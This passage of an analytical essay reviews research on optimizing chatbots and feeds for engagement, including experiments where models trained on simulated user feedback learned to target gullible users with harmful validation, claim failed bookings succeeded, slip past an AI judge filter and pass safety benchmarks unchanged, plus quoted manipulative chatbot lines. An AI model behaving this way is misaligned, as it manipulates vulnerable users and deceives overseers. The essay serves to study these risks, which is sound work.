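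Intensive users were more likely to still be using the chatbots a year later. People who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to stay, although they used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey. This is some evidence against the idea that emotional bonds keep people on a platform, and it fits the Replika result better than the rising sadness in the British trial. Zhang and colleagues also found that sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The associations were small, and nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not take the second survey.

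Two other studies suggest that chatbots can affect loneliness, but neither isolates the effect of emotional displays. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, people who turned to chatbots for companionship may have become lonelier over time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and spent more time with other people, even though 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. Some had asked other people for help they would normally have got from the chatbot. Evidently, a useful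 chatbot can take the place of human company even if it displays no affection.

Researchers also disagree about whether "attachment" and "dependency" are the right words for people's bonds with AI. A review of 12 studies, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, concludes that bonds with robots and chatbots can be personally meaningful, but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. Kirk and colleagues similarly concede that severe dependence means pursuing something despite harm to health or livelihood, and that their participants, drawn from the general public, showed no such harm.

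## Training models on the feedback of simulated people

Feedback-based training can change far more about a chatbot than its warmth. To study these changes, researchers have trained chatbots on the reactions of language models playing the users. Training on real people's reactions would be more direct, but a chatbot free to try whatever gets a good reaction could harm them, for example by encouraging a user's addiction.

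In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the feedback of simulated people to study gameable users, people a chatbot can lead to give it positive feedback by using harmful means. They say that repeatedly releasing a chatbot and collecting real ratings would have been very expensive.

### The training loop

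Each conversation began with one of about 130,000 situations written by a language model, such as a man with high blood pressure asking whether it was too late to quit smoking. The chatbot, Meta's Llama 3 8B, replied, and another model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated the reply from 1 to 10. Real users give feedback only occasionally, so the team counted only the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. Training then made replies like those with a thumbs up more likely and replies like those with a thumbs down less likely. The updated chatbot talked with simulated users again, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

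The team ran this loop in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with bookings | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
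| Advice on a risky choice | Later replies, if they had taken the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

Llama had already had safety training, and before the experiment nearly all its replies were harmless, except for some of its advice on risky choices. Within a few rounds, random variation in its wording led it to the harmful replies. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist who gambled was thinking of taking medication from work to sell, and the trained chatbot replied in part, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings." Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned the same kinds of behavior.

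Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup were unrealistic. The booking tool consistently failed, and users who took a risk had a good experience. The team wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not to measure how often it would.

The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but this became unstable and produced little more harm than one or two turns did. So we can't tell from their experiments whether a chatbot would learn to build someone's dependence first and exploit it later.

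### Two users in a hundred

It is unlikely that every person in a therapy-style conversation would reward bad advice, so the team reran that setting with a mixture of users, most of whom didn't reward encouragement of their harmful habits. The chatbot could see notes about each user, like those a memory feature stores. For "gameable" users, who did reward such encouragement, the notes included traits such as gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

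In another run, the notes differed only in favorite color, not gullibility, and the chatbot learned to give harmful advice to people who liked red but not to people who liked blue. In a run with no distinguishing notes, it learned to infer who was gameable from the conversation, though imperfectly. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

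Simple arithmetic explains why recognizing people pays. Suppose a harmful reply gains g rating points with a gameable user and loses c points with anyone else. If the chance that a given user is gameable is p, the reply raises the average rating only when

p × g > (1 − p) × c.

With no cues and p at 2%, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. If the user's notes or messages raise p to 90%, the gain only has to be more than a ninth of the loss.

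Needy farewells could persist for the same reason. A company would probably drop them if it had to send everyone the same reply, but a chatbot that could identify which users respond to neediness might use them only on those users and send everyone else a curiosity hook. Nobody has tested this, but in long relationships a companion app would have far better cues than a favorite color.

Average effects can hide this kind of targeting. Suppose a neutral farewell keeps 20 of every 100 departing users, and a trained chatbot keeps 70 of every 100 gameable users while making no difference to the rest. If 2% of users are gameable, the overall share who stay is

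0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 70 = 21 in 100.

A trial with 1,000 people per group would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a 1-point difference could not be distinguished from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need more than 25,000 people per group. Yet among a million departing users, a 1-point difference would mean that the chatbot kept 10,000 more people in the chat, all from a group of 20,000.

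If a developer pools all users' conversations and keeps the highest-rated sixteenth as good examples, users whose feedback can be gamed and who give the highest ratings could supply almost a third of those examples, even if they make up only 2% of users.

### Safety data, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

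The researchers also used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each update. This often reduced the harm but didn't reliably stop it. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked, but learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The judge missed much of this, even though the team had explicitly told it that hiding errors from the user was deceptive.

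A similar filter for emotional appeals might remove "please don't leave me" but allow "I'll just be here, I suppose." Users might also resist the subtler line less, in which case the filter would make the chatbot more effective at keeping them from leaving.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. The team used public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, in which a model finishes sentences, answers quiz questions after the user has suggested an answer, or comments on an essay that the user says they like. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original, and with 2% gameable users the differences disappeared. The tests didn't set off the harmful behavior because none of the questions came from a gullible patient. Chatbots trained with extra safety data scored better on the benchmarks but were still harmful in the therapy setting. The most reliable check is to inspect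 a chatbot's replies to the kinds of users it was trained on, which only the developer can do.

The team also asked one trained chatbot to write out its reasons before replying. Before telling a man addicted to methamphetamine to take a small dose, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". More often, it cited the user's well-being. These explanations are weak evidence that the chatbot had a goal of retaining users, because such explanations may not reflect what produces a reply and the team had to push hard to get them.

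### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

In El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), simulated people chose between messages instead of rating conversations. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news articles, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people each voted for one. Training made the model write more like the winning messages. In one version, the model also learned to predict the reasons the voters gave. Its instructions were always to stay faithful to the source.

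El and Zou report that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, but these percentages measure different things. The 7.5% means that simulated readers preferred the trained Qwen's post to the untrained Qwen's 57.5% of the time, 7.5 points above an even split. It doesn't measure clicks or time. The 188.6% is a relative increase from a very low starting point. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49.

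"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked whether a post contained any number that wasn't in the article. One flagged post said a bombing had killed 80 people, while the article said at least 78. The check would miss an invented quotation and would flag a correct figure from another source.

| What GPT-4o flagged | Model | Before training | After training | Relative change |
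|---|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| New numbers in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| New numbers in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |

Llama's posts became more popular with simulated readers too, by 2.4 points, while containing fewer invented numbers, so winning votes didn't require making things up. The headline result for elections also combines findings from two models. The 4.9-point gain in votes came from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populism came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that version of the training.

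The size of the harm depended on who the simulated people were. In the main experiment, many of them were characters from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but unsafe encouragement fell slightly on average, and Qwen's disinformation rose by 77%, compared with 189% in the main experiment.

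Much of that last difference probably comes from chance. The untrained Qwen wrote its posts without an audience, so its rate of disinformation should have been about the same in both experiments, but it was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other. The trained model's rate was 4.79% both times. The increase is probably real, but 17 posts are far too few to support a figure as precise as 188.6%.

El and Zou checked one result with real people. Across 49 products, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. Their statistical test assumes all 925 choices are independent, although each person made about two dozen, so the true uncertainty is larger than they report. Even so, this is good evidence that training on simulated people can make a short message more attractive to real ones, at least for electronics.

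### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Some researchers have trained models directly on how a simulated person feels, usually to make them better at emotional support. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent gave each simulated user a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the model playing the user reasoned about how that person would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The final score was the chatbot's reward.

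This training raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 13.3 to 79.2, about level with GPT-4o at the time. The share of conversations that ended with the user's mood close to zero fell from 76% to 9%. The team calls the reward "verifiable" because the score follows from explicit reasoning steps, but those steps describe an imaginary person's feelings. DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the model may have improved partly by learning what works on DeepSeek-V3.

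The chatbot learned to use much more praise and what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy, while advice remained rare. Deep empathy includes telling the user a personal story, which a chatbot would have to invent, as Kirk and colleagues' warm versions did. Wang and colleagues describe the trend only for the whole category, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from invented stories. They also instructed the chatbot to improve a friend's mood "or to make your relationship with them closer", which encourages displays of attachment even before training.

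When the simulated people were more reserved and harder to please, the trained chatbot scored only 66.4. It did worse than a chatbot trained with less reserved simulated people, even when the test users were reserved too. The team attributes this to reserved people giving too little feedback for the model to learn what works. A companion app may likewise learn fastest from the users who react most openly.

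Other projects use similar rewards with different safeguards. In *PERM* (2026), an AI judge estimates how positively a person seeking help would receive the reply. The reward is the harmonic mean of this estimate and two other scores, so a single low score reduces it sharply. With scores of 1, 1 and 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.73 but the harmonic mean is 0.43. A reply therefore can't get a high reward just by pleasing the user. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) rewards a reply according to how much better the simulated user feels after it than after other replies in the same situation.

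Training for empathy can also change a model's judgment. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports that rewarding a model based on simulated users' reactions shifted its standard for deciding who was at fault in a personal conflict. The shift was not limited to users who wanted validation, unlike the targeted harm in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The effect depended on a simulator that gave higher rewards for the replies validation-seekers prefer, and several results varied between training runs.

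### How well simulated people predict real ones

All these experiments show what an optimizer will find if people respond as the simulator does, but they can't show that people do.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with a simulated user can raise an assistant's score without making real people prefer it. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant in conversations with different simulated users, and AI judges scored the results. When the simulated user was a language model simply told to play a user, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 real people compared the assistants on writing tasks, they preferred this one to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, which is about chance.

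The team trained another copy of the assistant with a simulator fine-tuned on messages from real chatbot users. People preferred this copy to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time. A larger simulator model helped only if the team had fine-tuned it on real messages, so simulated people won't necessarily become more realistic just because language models improve.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. When GPT-4o played the customer, it was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. People also complained more readily and often sent very short messages. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulators fine-tuned to imitate people, including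 one trained on the same kind of real chats that had worked for Suh and colleagues, did worse than the best general models. Real data may therefore help only when it closely matches the situation being simulated.

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations. It gave the customer-service agent much higher ratings than people did for seeming humanlike, and higher ratings for willingness to use it again. A developer who relied on such ratings would overestimate how humanlike a chatbot seemed to users and how many of them would return.

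*PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users are also more sycophantic and relationship-seeking than real users from the start of a conversation. They remain relationship-seeking however the chatbot responds, whereas real users and chatbots influence each other. If simulated users are warm toward every chatbot, an optimizer can't learn from their feedback which emotional displays create warmth.

Polite, affectionate simulated users would also be unlikely to call a chatbot clingy or threaten to delete it. Training on their feedback could reward increasingly intense pleas without revealing when real people would become annoyed. The peak at moderate warmth that Kirk and colleagues found might not appear.

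A simulated user hasn't grown attached to an AI companion over a year of confiding in it, so it might also underestimate how strongly a plea would affect someone who has. Simulators may be least accurate for unusual groups, who matter most for targeting. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier findings that tests with simulated users give poor estimates of a system's performance and hide differences between demographic groups. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) describes a simulator meant to represent more kinds of people. It was trained on Reddit support groups and lets researchers set nine features of each simulated person.

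None of these experiments rewarded a model for winning sympathy for itself. Researchers could easily run such an experiment, for example by rewarding a chatbot whenever a simulated user decides not to delete it. If the chatbot learned to plead, this would show that ordinary training can produce displays of distress that nobody asked for. To estimate how well the pleas work, researchers would still have to show them to real people, but they could use a few fixed messages and avoid training any model on those people's reactions.

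## What recommender systems and headline tests selected for

Social media companies and news sites have spent years using people's reactions to choose posts and headlines. Those differ from a chatbot's emotional appeals, but the companies' records show which emotions get promoted when a company optimizes only for clicks or comments, and how much it gains from them.

### How a feed ranker works

A feed ranker decides the order in which a user sees posts. For each post, it predicts how likely that user is to react in various ways, such as liking it, commenting or sharing it. The company gives each kind of reaction a weight, and the ranker adds up the weighted predictions:

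score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where each p is the predicted chance of a reaction and each w is its weight. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. One was whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

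Changing a single weight can reorder the feed. Suppose a ranker scores three posts using only likes, which have a weight of 1, and angry reactions, whose weight varies. The table gives each post's predicted reactions per 100 views and its score under three weights for angry reactions.

| Post | Likes | Angry reactions | Score if anger counts 5 | Score if anger counts 1.5 | Score if anger counts 0 |
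|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's wedding photo | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A soup recipe | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A rant about a politician | 5 | 4 | 25 | 11 | 5 |

The rant ranks first at a weight of 5, although it gets the fewest reactions of any kind, and last at a weight of 1.5. Facebook used all three of these weights between 2017 and 2020.

### Facebook's angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents, reported that Facebook's ranker counted each reaction as five likes from 2017. People had been posting and talking to each other less, which Facebook hoped to reverse. Its staff reasoned that picking an emoji took an extra step, so it signaled a stronger emotional impression than a like. Replies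 to a post counted for up to 30 likes. In 2018 the company reorganized the feed around "meaningful social interactions", a metric that favored posts that started conversations, particularly between family and friends.

Nobody had singled out anger, which was the least used reaction. In a typical week, people clicked it 429 million times, compared with 11 billion times for love and 63 billion for likes. At five likes each, the angry reactions would have been worth about 2 billion likes and the love reactions 55 billion, so overall the formula favored love far more than anger.

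But in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. According to Nieman Lab (2021), a report from outside the company that year found that the shift to meaningful interactions had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. Some people also used the angry emoji to show that they disliked a post, as Mark Zuckerberg had once encouraged, and the ranker then showed them more posts like it.

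In 2018, Facebook reduced the weight of each of its five emoji reactions in ranking posts to four times that of a like. The next year, employees proposed reducing the angry reaction to one like or zero, while keeping love and sad at four because they seemed safer. The company dropped the worldwide version of this plan at the last minute. In 2020, after research showed that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 likes. That September, it cut anger to zero and raised love and sad to two.

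Users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. The company adjusted other signals at the same time, so the weight on anger may not explain all of the improvement. Still, if anger had been keeping many people on the site, removing its weight should have reduced activity. The company had apparently spread anger for three years to get engagement it could have had anyway.

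Facebook's final weights rewarded sad and tender reactions, which its staff considered safe. A chatbot's plea would probably make people feel sad or tender too, so a company that screened its chatbot for the well-known harms of social media could let displays of distress through.

A penalty can also fail if the scores have no upper limit. Facebook demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that a few scored as high as a billion, so halving those scores still left the posts at the top. Similarly, if a chatbot developer cut every plea's score by a fixed fraction, the chatbot would still send the pleas that the reward model overrated most.

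### An audit of Twitter

Outside researchers could not use Twitter's own records to study its ranker, so Milli and colleagues collected the ranker's output from users. In February 2023, 806 people installed a browser extension that gathered the first ten tweets the ranker had selected for them, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

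The ranker's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more sadness and anxiety (by a little over 0.2 each). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. The picks were also more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24) and left readers feeling worse about that side. Readers felt more of every emotion the team measured, including happiness, but sadness rose the least.

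Overall, users liked the ranker's picks very slightly more than the most recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political picks less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. This resembles the pattern in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where some participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, although the Twitter evidence on time and on preferences comes from different users.

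Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranked feed would leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test new rankers partly by whether users keep coming back. This was the only one of their five hypotheses that the data did not support, so testing for retention had not been enough to remove the anger.

### Upworthy's headlines

Upworthy, a site that branded itself as a source of positive news, had 80 million visitors in November 2013. Its editors commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story and tested the most promising on random groups of visitors. According to *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023), this testing helped Upworthy and its rivals discover the style now known as clickbait.

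*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of the tests, which covered 53,699 headlines. In relative terms, each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so a negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or about one extra click for every 3,000 times the headline appeared.

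*Negativity drives online news consumption* reports that sad words in headlines raised clicks, words of joy and fear lowered them, and angry words had no clear effect. Each effect was under 1% for a typical difference between headlines. These results may not carry over to chatbots, because a frightened chatbot is asking for protection, while a frightening headline describes danger in the world. If they did carry over, a sad plea from a chatbot would do slightly better than a frightened one.

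Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, disclosed that 22% of its tests were probably not properly randomized, most likely because a server cache showed everyone the same headline for a while. Robertson's team repeated its analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

Click rates can differ far more between complete headlines than the effect of a single word suggests. For one story about a little girl and some cartoons, the best of four headlines ended "It Still Crushed Me" and got clicks from 1.10% of viewers, while the worst got 0.66%. All four contained negative words, but the best one combined sadness with curiosity by leaving out what had happened, much like the curiosity hook in the farewell experiment. Some of the difference may be luck. The average headline in the archive appeared about 3,800 times and got about 52 clicks, which gives its click rate a margin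 of error of nearly 0.4 percentage points. Still, a search over headlines doesn't require a theory of which words work, so it can keep a winning combination that no editor could explain.

Clicking and sharing also seem to favor different emotions. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites earlier research on Twitter in which each word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. Attempts to replicate that finding have had mixed results, and at Upworthy moral language lowered clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because reading is private and sharing is public. People may share outrage partly to show others where they stand. Talking to an AI companion is usually private too, so clicks, which favored sadness over anger, may be a better guide to it than shares.

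### Teaching people what to write

A ranker that picks the angriest posts can also make later posts angrier, because people notice which of their posts do well. Facebook gave high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt, because it expected publishers and politicians to learn what got them seen.

The best evidence that people learn this way comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues. They collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users and trained a classifier to detect moral outrage. If a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual one day, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next. The effect was weaker for people in politically extreme networks and for people with a long history of tweeting, who had perhaps already learned what their followers liked.

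Those data could not rule out other causes, so the team ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants joined a simulated network and made 30 choices between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible. Throughout the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average, and people chose it more often as they went on. What they had seen beforehand also affected their choices. Those who had scrolled through a mostly outraged feed favored outrage by about five to one on their first choice, before getting any likes.

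Sadness and fear may not spread in the same way. When Brady and colleagues repeated their analysis of real tweets for negative emotion in general, the effect was smaller among politically engaged users and absent among others.

### When the system writes the message

A feed ranker can influence writers only indirectly. Writers have opinions, reputations and limited time, and doubling the approval they receive changes what they write the next day by only a few percent. Training changes a chatbot directly, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations, and the change reaches every user at once.

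A ranker also depends on people to write moving posts, whereas a model trained on clicks or replies can write a new one for a single reader, then use the reader's response to try again in the next message. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system has little incentive to change people if its outputs hardly affect them, and a strong incentive if it can influence them easily. By that reasoning, the incentive should be stronger for a chatbot in a long private conversation than for a ranker that arranges other people's posts.

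Human writers sometimes restrain themselves as well. Facebook's users disliked getting angry reactions, which may have discouraged some users from provoking them. A chatbot has no such dislike unless its developer trains it to have an equivalent.

On the other hand, a chatbot developer has more control than a social media company. Facebook could not instruct billions of people to stop writing angry posts, but a chatbot company can use a prompt to tell its model not to plead with users, train it not to, and check every reply before sending it. The company would also find it harder to blame anyone else for what the chatbot writes.

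### How much do feeds change people?

Facebook and Instagram took part in large experiments during the 2020 US election. Researchers replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for up to three months and found no significant effect on how those users felt about the opposing party. Showing people less content from sources on their own side had no detectable effect on polarization either.

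In a later experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter). A language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some people and inserted more of them for others.

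People who saw fewer of the posts ended up 2.1 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to at least three years of recent change in American attitudes. Seeing fewer or more of the posts also moved people's anger by about 5 points and their sadness by about 4 while they were scrolling, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

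The extension demoted an average of 85 posts per person each day in one experiment and inserted only 11 in the other, yet the effects were about the same size. Both estimates are imprecise, but a modest number of strong messages may have most of the effect of a much larger number.

Whether hostility increases engagement is less clear. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in engagement, and hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts. After the final version appeared in 2025, The Decoder reported that people whose feeds contained less hostility spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. Any gain from hostility was therefore small, which is consistent with Facebook seeing no loss in engagement when it stopped counting angry reactions.

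The 2020 experiments may also have missed an effect because they came too late. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more engaged and more conservative in some views. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed hostility between the parties.

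The likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, according to Nature Asia, and they kept following them after the feed was no longer ranked. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that the Meta experiments could not show whether early exposure had already shaped people's views. A trial that removes emotional displays from a companion app could have the same flaw. If long-term users are already attached, they might not change much when the displays stop, even if the displays caused the attachment.

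### Surveys and return visits

One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. The resulting feed was happier and less angry than Twitter's, but it mostly removed hostility toward the reader's own side. Readers still saw about as much hostility toward their opponents, and fewer tweets from those opponents. Tuning a chatbot on satisfaction surveys might similarly remove the pleas that annoy people and leave the flattery.

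Companies rarely have enough survey answers to rank by, so they still rely mostly on clicks and other engagement signals. They also use retention in A/B tests of new rankers, and some researchers have proposed using the timing of return visits to judge whether recommendations have lasting value. Retention is a better proxy for value than clicks if people return because they value what they found, but they may return to an AI companion for other reasons.

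### Algorithms or users?

People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranker, and much of the early research could not separate the ranker's effect from the effect of whom people chose to follow. On YouTube, for example, later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had believed that recommendations led viewers there step by step.

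The Twitter audit is stronger evidence against the ranker because both sets of tweets came from the same users' feeds, and those users said they did not prefer the angrier political tweets the ranker had picked. The audit may also understate the ranker's influence. The later experiment on X found that a ranker changes whom people follow, so the chronological feed already reflects the ranker's earlier choices.

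Upworthy's headline tests are the best evidence that people's tendency to click on negative words exists without a ranker. The tests showed visitors headlines at random, with no personal ranking, and people who had come to a positive news site still clicked more on headlines with negative words. A ranker detects this tendency, modestly amplifies it, and over time influences what people write and whom they follow.

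With chatbots, users share less of the responsibility because the developer's system writes every reply. They still have some, since some of them ask for a jealous or needy character.

### From anger to sympathy

The history of feeds and headlines is good evidence that optimization finds emotional triggers nobody specified. Facebook tried to encourage conversations among friends but ended up promoting angry political posts. Upworthy's editors wanted clicks on positive stories, but their readers clicked more on headlines with sad words. Similarly, a company that optimized a chatbot only for longer chats could end up with one that pleads with users to keep talking.

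The effect sizes are much less alarming. If a plea keeps 20 of every 100 users who try to leave, an improvement like Upworthy's 2.3% would raise that to about 20.5. The larger gain in the political persuasion experiments suggests 26, but reaching that would take about a dozen improvements of Upworthy's size, each adding fully to the last. These figures are averages, though, and the effects on a few people could be large.

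The comparison is weakest on the type of emotion. People have a reason to resist a plea, because it is a request for their time, comfort or money. An angry post makes no request and directs their anger at somebody else. Sadness did raise clicks at Upworthy, and Twitter's ranker amplified it about half as much as anger. But the sad headlines and tweets were about people, not the platforms.

Triggers also seem to lose their effect with use. Upworthy's click rates fell as the site aged, and the drop was far larger than the effect of any emotional word. A typical difference in the site's age was associated with about 27% lower odds of a click. Robertson and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the headlines worked best when their style was new, although the audience may have changed too. Upworthy's editors had to write every new headline themselves, up to 25 per story. A chatbot can write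 thousands of new pleas in an afternoon, so its developer could replace each one as soon as users began to tire of it.

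## Chatbots and advertisements optimized on live users

A few companies have optimized chatbot replies on live users, as Upworthy did with headlines, and have published the results. Their experiments used real people, unlike the training on simulated users, so they show how much this optimization can change a product and what kinds of reply it favors. None of the companies set out to make a chatbot seem hurt or frightened.

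### Chai's reward model

On the companion app Chai, people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company behind the app trained a reward model without paying anyone to rate replies. The company labeled a reply as engaging if the user then sent at least one more message, or at least two in later versions, and trained a small language model to predict this label. For each reply, the app then generated four drafts and sent the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N selection).

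According to the abstract, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The largest gain in conversation length in the body of the paper is 54%, which includes about 17 points from switching to a better chatbot. With the chatbot held fixed, the best reward model lengthened conversations by 51%.

The two main figures also come from different tests. To measure retention, Irvine and colleagues gave new users a chatbot with one of three reward models or with no reward model, and counted how many users were still active 30 days later.

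| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that produced the longest conversations retained the fewest extra users. Perhaps some replies kept people typing but annoyed them, as the needy farewells did in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The second reward model would count such a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button to regenerate it. A company that wants users to return therefore has a commercial reason to filter out some pleas that optimizing for conversation length alone would keep.

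The gain in conversation length rose with more training data, from a few percent with 62,000 examples to about 50% with 24 million, and it had not leveled off. About 14 points of that rise came from showing the reward model more of each conversation. The gain grew much faster than Aouad and colleagues' rule would predict. One possible reason is that whether someone sends another message is a very noisy label, since people also stop for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so the reward model learns almost nothing from a small dataset.

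The effect of extra drafts was closer to what the theory predicts. Going from 4 drafts to 8 lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and going from 4 to 16 lengthened them by 13.6%. The two doublings therefore added nearly equal amounts, as in the bell-curve formula. Chai still used four drafts, partly because extra drafts cost more to generate and partly because people dislike waiting. Each second of artificial delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

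The main reason not to expect such gains elsewhere is that the starting model was weak. Chai used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the company had fine-tuned on novels. It was so easy to improve that another developer's version of the same model lengthened conversations by 16% without a reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model likewise helped weak models much more than strong ones.

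Chai's next published result doesn't settle how much a strong model would gain. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report tests in which Chai randomly chose one of three models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters, to write each reply in a conversation. Over 30 days, the mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both engagement and retention, although each of the three models alone did worse than GPT-3.5 on engagement. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the replies. But Chai had fine-tuned its own models for conversation and selected their replies with a reward model, while GPT-3.5 was a general product that Chai could use only through OpenAI's interface.

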